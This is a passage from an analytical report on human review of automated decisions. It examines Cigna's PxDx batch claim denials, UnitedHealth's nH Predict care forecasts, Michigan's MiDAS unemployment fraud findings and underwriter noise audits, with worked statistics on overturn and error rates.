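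The checks improve the program only if the insurer acts on the results. Checking a small random sample corrects few individual errors, yet eight of the 15 insurers that did audits told Klein and Li that their main reason was to find misrepresentation or fraud. Two said it was to find weaknesses in the program. Munich Re has seen insurers run holdouts with no procedure for turning the results into new rules, which inconveniences applicants without improving the program.

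Because audits kept finding serious conditions in medical records, Munich Re tested what would happen if insurers checked electronic health records before making an offer. Underwriters reassessed more than 800 old applications with the records added. In 4% of cases, they would have declined an applicant who had received an offer through the accelerated process, and in another 8% they would have taken a closer look. The share of applications that could be decided without an exam still rose from 68% to 79%, because underwriters could also use the records to clear healthy people about whom the insurer had previously known too little.

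## Doctors who signed off algorithmic denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Life insurers check random samples of their algorithms' approvals because a wrong approval costs them money. When a health insurer wrongly denies a claim, the patient or the doctor bears the cost, and the insurer may not learn of the mistake unless one of them appeals. Many US states therefore require a doctor to make the final decision to refuse payment on medical grounds.

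Doctors at Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest US health insurers, signed off algorithmic denials. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial that software had selected. Patients allege that UnitedHealth staff had to keep close to a computer's forecast of how long each patient would need care. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

### How PxDx selected claims to deny

When a doctor bills for a test, the claim contains one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who decides claims for the insurer.

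In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to former employees, the medical directors then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna had a financial reason to want quick denials. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director then reviewed it. This could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims individually, at even $200 each, would have cost about $3.6 million, so the plan made financial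 sense only if hardly anyone read the files. Cigna added the test, although the staff who assessed the idea expected "a negative customer experience".

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Internal records that ProPublica reviewed show Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month, and 121,000 in the first two months of the year. Two others denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in the same two months. Together, the three signed about 264,000 denials, probably most of the total.

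Cigna allowed much more time for prior authorizations, which come before treatment. Its internal dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for each one, as Rucker and Armstrong reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024). The two speeds imply very different amounts of work:

**300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours**

**300,000 × 4 minutes = 20,000 hours**

The table converts these hours into staff, assuming that a doctor spends six hours a day on reviews for 40 working days.

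| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 21 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 83 |

Cigna shared the dashboards with a little over 70 doctors, who could not have spent four minutes on each of these claims even if they had done nothing else. Prior authorizations may concern complex surgery, so four minutes is probably too long for a routine blood test. But even one minute per claim would have required 21 full-time doctors, and the actual reviews took less than half of one doctor's time.

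The doctor who signed 121,000 denials would have spent about 40 hours on them at the average speed, or an hour per working day. Spending four minutes on each would have taken about six years.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so doctors didn't necessarily spend that long on each claim. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once may not look at any of them individually. On paper, a doctor still decided every claim, so review coverage was 100%.

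### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a longer reply on its website, Cigna described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. It used the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received them, and paid 94% of the claims automatically. Doctors could appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code.

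The 94% payment rate is a point in Cigna's favor. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. But a high payment rate doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. If one in ten was wrong, Cigna should have covered 30,000 of the claims it denied.

Cigna is also right that less was at stake than in a prior authorization, because the patient had already had the test. It added that doctors in its network should not bill patients for claims denied through PxDx, which would leave the doctors unpaid. Some patients still received bills, usually for a few hundred dollars.

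Resubmitting a claim helps if the clinic entered the wrong code, but not if the code is right and Cigna's list is wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which he probably could not have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

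A doctor who read the file might have caught this mistake the first time. But the second Cigna doctor considered the appeal and made the same mistake, so more time would not have been enough if the doctors applied the same rule again.

Cigna compared PxDx with Medicare's system for rejecting claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica reported that Medicare's system automatically rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna had told van Terheyden that his test was not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgment.

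Cigna replied that PxDx did not involve algorithms. It repeated this in court while admitting that it used PxDx to determine medical necessity (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is a fixed procedure for comparing codes, which is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. But it may not meet the strict definition of a model, and if it doesn't, validators might never check the list.

Muney's defense of the system is stronger. He argued that individual reviews would require many more doctors and make health care more expensive. If the list is right, reading 300,000 files would achieve little, but somebody has to check the list. Cigna could have picked 300 denials at random for each of the 50 procedures and spent four minutes on each denial. That would have taken 1,000 hours, or about four doctors for two months, and would probably have revealed which diagnoses were missing from the list. Checking a sample would not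 have satisfied a law that requires a doctor to consider each claim, but signing denials in batches probably didn't either.

### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna's doctors had more time to decide prior authorization requests, but some still felt rushed. Debby Day, a medical director there from 2005 to 2022, told Rucker and Armstrong that her managers cared more about speed than about correct decisions. Nurses could approve requests themselves, so Day mostly saw the ones they had recommended denying or were unsure about.

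Cigna's monthly dashboard gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that exactly reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the rest:

**score = cases decided × minutes allowed per case ÷ minutes worked**

At four minutes per prior authorization, a doctor who spends eight hours on them must decide 120 to score 100%. Spending eight minutes on each halves the score. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. In this example, 70% is 84 cases a day, or just under six minutes each.

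The score did not measure whether the decisions were right. Day asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. She also described mistakes she had caught because she worked slowly. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip.

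Cigna disputed much of this account. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said that four minutes was the average time its doctors took, not a limit. It also said that it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, that the reporters' copy was inaccurate, and that pay did not depend on denials or on time per case. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that transaction volume was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

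Day and another former medical director said the quickest way to clear a case was to deny it, because a nurse had already drafted the wording. Cigna replied that doctors in a hurry would find it much faster to approve everything, since denials need closer analysis and a letter. That may be true when a doctor starts a case from scratch. But when a nurse has already recommended a denial and written the reasons, the doctor can agree with a few clicks but needs to do research to disagree. A speed target then encourages doctors to accept the recommendation, whether it came from a nurse or a computer.

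### A forecast of how long patients need care

UnitedHealth's nH Predict makes forecasts instead of matching codes. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. In these plans, private insurers provide government-funded Medicare benefits. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020.

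After a serious fall, a patient may spend weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. nH Predict uses experience with similar patients to estimate how long the stay will last, how much the patient will recover, and how much help they will need afterward.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors decides. The company says that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care.

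However, the company itself says that coordinators use the forecast to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. The tool could therefore influence denials even if no medical director saw its output. Suppose a patient needs 25 days of care, but the tool forecasts 15. If the coordinator schedules a review for day 15, the insurer may stop paying then. With a forecast of 25 days, that review might have happened ten days later. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

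### How closely staff had to follow the forecast

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported that managers aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted. This is the most specific evidence that staff had little room to disagree with it. UnitedHealth has called the tool a guide.

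One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours, which is far too small a margin to be a reasonable target for one patient. The target would still be very tight if it applied to a coordinator's average. Twenty patients with 20-day forecasts would have 400 days between them, so the coordinator could allow only four extra days in total. If one patient needed an extra week because of an infection, others would have to leave early to make up for it.

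The patients' lawsuit goes further, alleging that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the forecasts, even when patients needed more care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The complaint cites STAT as its source, so it does not independently support STAT's reporting. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the plaintiffs' allegations about its conduct.

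UnitedHealth's own records could settle much of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). It also required the internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, but not the tool's source code.

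*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined denial rates using more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three companies together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*. According to the Minnesota court's summary of the findings, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) adds that the insurer's denial rate for prior authorization requests rose every year while it was automating the process.

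A doubling on that scale deserves an explanation, but it doesn't show that nH Predict was the cause or that the additional denials were wrong. An insurer that goes from refusing 10 requests in 100 to refusing 20 may have begun to deny necessary care, or it may have stopped paying for unnecessary care. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny a prior authorization, and that care coordinators stopped using it for any part of those reviews in May 2023. The second statement suggests that coordinators had used it for some part of the reviews until then.

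### Too little time or too little freedom

The doctors who signed PxDx denials may have been free to reject one, but they could hardly find a reason to in 1.2 seconds. If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, naviHealth's coordinators could talk to patients and read their records but would have risked their jobs by acting on what they learned.

Hiring more people would help only with the lack of time. Cigna could have hired enough doctors to read every file. But if naviHealth doubled its coordinators and kept a 1% target, each coordinator would know their patients better but have even less room to help them. A coordinator with ten patients instead of 20 would have only two extra days to divide among them. So naviHealth's having 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors isn't evidence that its oversight worked.

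An insurer can tell from computer logs when reviewers have too little time, as Cigna's records show. It is harder to tell whether they are free to disagree with a forecast, because staff who agree may be obeying a target or may simply think the forecast is right. How often they disagree is a clue. In Munich Re's data on accelerated life insurance, reviewers with more evidence chose a different risk class in 19% of cases. Predicting how quickly an 85-year-old will recover from a fracture is probably no easier than choosing a risk class. If staff depart from such forecasts for only 1% of patients, the insurer should ask clinicians who have no target to review a random sample of the same patients. If those clinicians disagree much more often, the target is probably keeping staff from disagreeing.

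The two problems can also occur together, as Day's account suggests. A doctor may be free to disagree but have so little time that agreeing is the only practical choice. Time and freedom may still not be enough, because people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias).

### Why a 90% overturn rate is not a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knew it, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). Their underlying claim is that more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed them, as Zachary (2026), in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, notes, so the figure is an overturn rate that covers only appealed denials. The figure spread again on social media in September 2026, which led Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, to explain that the case was almost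 three years old.

The two invented insurers below have the same number of appeals and the same overturn rate. The table assumes that every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| All denials | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 180 | 180 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| **Overturn rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
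| **Error rate among all denials** | **10%** | **90%** |

At insurer A, 18% of wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with about 0.2% of rightly denied patients. At insurer B, 2% of both groups appeal. Someone who saw only the 200 appeals could not tell the insurers apart. They would know only that at least 180 of the 10,000 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 99.8%.

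To narrow the range, they would need to know how much likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal than a correctly denied one. If *k* is that ratio, then

**odds that a denial is wrong = odds that an appeal succeeds ÷ k**

An overturn rate of 90% means the odds that an appealed denial was wrong are 9 to 1. If wrongly denied patients are three times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, the odds that any given denial is wrong are 3 to 1, an error rate of 75%. If they are nine times as likely, the error rate is 50%. It falls to 10%, as at insurer A, only if they are 81 times as likely. An overturn rate of 90% is therefore a bad sign, though it doesn't establish a 90% error rate.

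The error rate could also be higher than 90%. A very ill patient with no family nearby may have the strongest case for more care and be the least able to appeal. If wrongly denied patients were half as likely to appeal as other denied patients, a 90% success rate on appeal would mean that about 95% of denials were wrong.

Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. Van Terheyden's first appeal failed although his test was justified. A reviewer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent new records, and the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

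An error rate for denials would not be an error rate for nH Predict either, because the tool also makes forecasts for patients whose whole stay the insurer pays for. To measure its accuracy, someone would need to compare its forecasts for all patients with the care they turned out to need. The actual length of stay is a poor substitute, because an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day can make the prediction come true.

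### How few errors appeals correct

Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals for 300,000 denials. If 30,000 of those denials were wrong, half of the errors would remain even if every appeal came from someone wrongly denied and succeeded. The real appeal rate may be much lower. According to Healthcare Dive, an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that members appealed 0.2% of denied claims in 2021. At that rate there would be 600 appeals, and at least 98% of the errors would remain.

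Few people will spend months on an appeal over a few hundred dollars. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, told ProPublica that, from a cost perspective, an insurer might as well deny everything and see who appeals.

Patients in nursing facilities have more to gain from an appeal, but they cannot wait as long for a decision. When an insurer stops paying, they must leave, pay for the care themselves, or find someone else who will. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say they paid up to $70,000 to continue their care. Gene Lokken, the 91-year-old whose estate leads the case, had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth confirms that Lokken's side appealed and that the company did not cover the services he received after the denial.

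Overturn rates are still useful inside an insurer. If the people who appeal stay much the same, a jump from 40% to 70% is a warning that something has changed, and comparing doctors who handle similar cases may show who is denying too much. Day was asking for this information. To measure the error rate itself, an insurer needs to review a random sample of denials, as life insurers do with approvals, so that the result doesn't depend on who appeals. With 300 cases, it could measure a 10% error rate to within 3.4 percentage points.

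### The lawsuits in 2026

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, and others joined later. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He accepted Cigna's argument that they had no standing to claim PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This shows how hard it can be for patients to find out whether a doctor considered their claim or software selected it for denial.

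A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The stipulation asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. The trial was then set for November 30, 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witness interviews.

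The UnitedHealth case began in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review process they had paid for.

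UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, so the plaintiffs can also seek evidence about other members. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification and required both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

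These dates may have changed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) shows that on September 1 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and asked both sides to propose other new deadlines. She also let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which limits customers' claims for damages over prices that a regulator has accepted. The court had not certified a class when UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days later.

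Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might not show how many denials were wrong. Tunheim dismissed the claims that would have required the court to decide whether patients were entitled to more care, so the case now depends on who made the decisions.

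## Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance

In the US, unemployment insurance is a public program that pays a temporary income to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency runs the state's program with money from taxes on employers. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency's computer system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), was involved in about 67,700 findings that people had claimed benefits fraudulently.

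The agency later rechecked all of these findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed most of them. This makes the case unusually informative, because public evidence about the health insurers' denials comes mainly from patients who appealed, and they may not be typical.

### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Under Michigan law, an overpayment was fraud only if the claimant had intentionally misled the agency about something important. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS determined that a claimant had done so.

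Employers reported how much they had paid each worker in a quarter, and MiDAS compared these reports with the weeks for which the worker had claimed benefits. The agency asked employers to break the pay down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.

Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in six weeks, loses the job, and correctly claims $300 a week in benefits for the next seven. Averaging the wages over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden seven weeks of pay. The agency would demand the $2,100 in benefits back and add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500. Any unpaid debt would grow by 1% a month.

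Before finding fraud, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS found fraud if the claimant picked "I needed the money" as the reason, even if they had also denied lying, or if they answered that somebody else had filed the claim for them. The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

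Judge David Lawson accepted that averaging wages could be a reasonable way to investigate an overpayment. But he considered it unfair to find fraud based only on a conflict with averaged wages.

### Silence as an admission

Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by mail. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS issued a finding that they had deliberately misled the agency. The US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it reviewed had been decided this way, after a missed deadline.

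People had many innocent reasons not to answer the questionnaires. MiDAS reviewed claims up to six years old, so it sent questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. Its emails did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, it kept sending mail to the same address. The previous questionnaire had warned people that not responding would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*.

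Some people probably saw the questions and ignored them. Someone had opened one plaintiff's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding. But people ignore questions for many reasons, so not answering is weak evidence that they lied.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 flagged people committed fraud. If 60% of those 200 and half of the other 800 don't reply, 120 guilty and 400 innocent people stay silent. A rule that treats silence as an admission would count all 520 as guilty, though only 23% of them committed fraud, hardly more than the 20% among everyone flagged.

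### Fewer staff and a push to find fraud

In 2012, about a year before the launch, the agency was cutting 432 jobs, which would leave it with about 800 employees. The Associated Press' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* reported that officials blamed the job cuts on reduced federal funding and expected technology to streamline the work. Cournoyer's *Jobless Feel Pain as Michigan Cuts Unemployment Workers* reported that the agency answered fewer than 10% of more than a million customer service calls that August. However, 177 of the 432 jobs belonged to temporary workers hired during the recession, and neither report shows how many of those who left had handled fraud cases.

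The agency would have needed only about 25 examiners, or 3% of its remaining staff, to review the fraud findings. This assumes that each review took an hour and that examiners spent six hours a day on reviews. The 67,700 findings work out to about 147 per working day.

The agency also wanted more fraud findings. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud "because it is viewed as too punitive on the claimant". CSG wanted an examiner to review each decision MiDAS recommended, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to go against the recommendation. The agency instead let MiDAS complete many cases without human review.

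False findings also brought the state money. The state fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Lawmakers took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

### Twenty-two months until the shutdown

Judges who heard appeals upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings, compared with 21% of its decisions in other cases, according to a state audit covered in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and appeals settled only 4,955 of the 67,700 cases. The number of appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015.

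Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy group, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, it is unclear which of two successive directors he told.

In April 2015 several claimants, a union and a legal nonprofit, the Sugar Law Center, sued state officials in federal court (*Zynda v. Arwood*, 2016). Journalists and a University of Michigan law professor, Steve Gray, were also drawing attention to the false accusations. That August the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automated fraud decisions, which had run for 22 months, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

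Moffett-Massey still defended the practice. When a Department of Labor official wrote in September that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud, she replied that her agency could find no such rule. In November the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

### What the recheck found

The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from the recheck's first results, in late 2016. The agency had reviewed 22,427 automated findings and decided that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. Michigan congressman Sander Levin pressed the state to review the rest. The agency agreed to a review when it settled the federal lawsuit in February 2017.

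The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| | Decided by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

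The final reversal rates were 85% for the automated group and 44% for the investigators' group. People often compare the 44% with 93%, which is an early result for only the first batch of automated cases. If that whole batch is included in the 40,195 automated cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the automated findings it checked later.

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In the example above, someone who had made an honest mistake would owe $2,100 instead of $10,500.

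The examiners also overturned every finding that rested only on a person's failure to reply, though some of these people had probably lied. The 85% is therefore best read as the share of findings the agency made without good enough grounds, which is a reasonable definition of error for accusations of fraud.

(Some accounts, such as Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. That matches the agency's early estimate of everyone whose case it was rechecking, including people whose findings it went on to uphold. The 44,000 or so reversed findings probably belong to about 32,000 people, since some people had more than one.)

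### Would a person have prevented the harm?

The agency reversed about 9,900 findings that it had referred to an investigator, so involving a person clearly did not prevent the harm. It is much harder to tell how much a person's involvement reduced the harm.

The cases decided by computer alone and those with staff involvement differed from the start. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that had also included contact with the claimant. In many of the computer-only cases, the claimant never responded. If investigators simply received stronger cases, they could have found fraud in every one and still been wrong less often than the computer, without preventing any wrongful findings.

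But the 44% could also make the investigators look worse than they were. The recheck covered only findings of fraud, so it left out everyone whom an investigator had cleared. Suppose investigators received 1,000 cases with the same mix as the computer's, or 150 real frauds and 850 others. If they confirmed all the frauds and 44% of their findings were wrong, the number of people they found guilty would be

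**150 ÷ 0.56 = 268**

Only 118 of these would be innocent, so the investigators would have cleared 732 of the 850 innocent people, or 86%. On these assumptions, the same 44% is consistent with staff preventing between none and 86% of the false findings. The true share is probably in between, and the agency would need to count the cleared cases to narrow the range.

It is also unclear how much the staff decided. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit first alleged that no human took part, then dropped that claim and argued that the oversight was cursory. Staff who decided cases used the same rules as MiDAS, and those rules required them to find fraud when someone did not reply. For one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in his answers to an old questionnaire and opened the case, which MiDAS closed automatically about four hours later. An agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of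 an automated decision.

In these records, even the share of findings counted as automated depends on how "automated" is defined. In its final count, the agency attributed 64% of the rechecked findings to the computer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reports an agency estimate that about 14.8% of all findings might have been automated as the *Zynda* plaintiffs used the term.

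By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 cases in which staff had been involved in the original decision and reversed 6,872 of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged the wages over a quarter | 72% |
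| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% |

A more careful reader might have caught the cases with no overpayment. But averaging was agency policy and staff had to follow it too, so even an examiner with plenty of time would have made the same mistake as the computer. Michigan's problem therefore differed from Cigna's, where doctors had too little time to disagree with the software, and from naviHealth's, where staff allegedly had too little freedom to do so.

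One examiner with permission to question those rules could have exposed the problem within days of the first findings. A random sample of 20 findings would contain about 17 mistakes at an error rate of 85%, and about nine even at 44%. The examiner would have had to call the claimants and ask employers for weekly wages, because rereading the file under the same rules would have confirmed nearly every finding.

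### Refunds, lawsuits and a new law

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and trained staff at the agency now investigated and decided every fraud case.

Refunds did not make up for the homes and credit ratings some people had lost. A separate class action for damages, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, took nearly nine years and went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that the court ruled 4–3 in July 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over such violations of their rights. In January 2024, a judge approved a $20 million settlement covering only people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To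 UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 filed claims.

The officials in charge did not have to pay damages in the federal case that Pak had joined. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took any money, and the judges found no earlier case that clearly made this procedure unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the forms themselves violated the Constitution.

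Some of the old rules stayed in use after the automated decisions ended. As late as March 2020, choosing "I needed the money" could still lead to an accusation of fraud, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*. The agency has also made the opposite mistake, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Rechecking fraud findings would not reveal such payments, so the agency also needs to check a sample of the claims it approves.

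## How reliably underwriters and other reviewers catch errors

Holdouts, audits and appeals all depend on a person who can recognize a wrong decision. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving many professionals the same case or by giving them advice the experimenters know is wrong.

### Underwriters who priced the same cases

In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented the same cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurer, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem*. The cases concerned policies to insure financial firms against fraud. Kahneman described them as realistic and like those the underwriters saw every day, in an account given in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019).

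Executives expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. It was 43% for claims adjusters who valued identical claims. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman put the difference between underwriters at about 50%.

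These percentages are the difference between two underwriters' prices divided by the average of the two. For example, quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 are 55% apart. The customer would pay 76% more if the file went to the second underwriter instead of the first.

Kahneman called this kind of exercise a noise audit. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree, and an insurer can measure it without knowing the right answer. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, an article that preceded the book, describe audits at two financial services firms. About 70 professionals took part at one and 50 at the other. They spent half a day on two to four cases, without knowing that the study was about consistency. The average difference was 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Among people with at least five years in the job it was 46% and 62%, so experience made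 little difference. (The article doesn't name the firms, and one may be the insurer in the book, so these results may not be independent of the 55%.)

*So, You Think You Can Underwrite?*, by Pui and Feddersen, reports an even larger gap. Underwriters may expect a colleague to differ from them by 27%, but the actual difference can reach 79%.

### When the reviewer is the standard

A model can be right and still disagree with most of its reviewers. Suppose a model always gives the correct price, and underwriters' quotes scatter evenly around that price. If two underwriters typically differ by 55%, one underwriter will typically differ from the perfect model by

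**55% ÷ √2 = about 39%**

If the quotes follow a bell curve in percentage terms, a reviewer who flagged every price that differed from their own by more than 10% would flag more than 80% of the model's correct prices.

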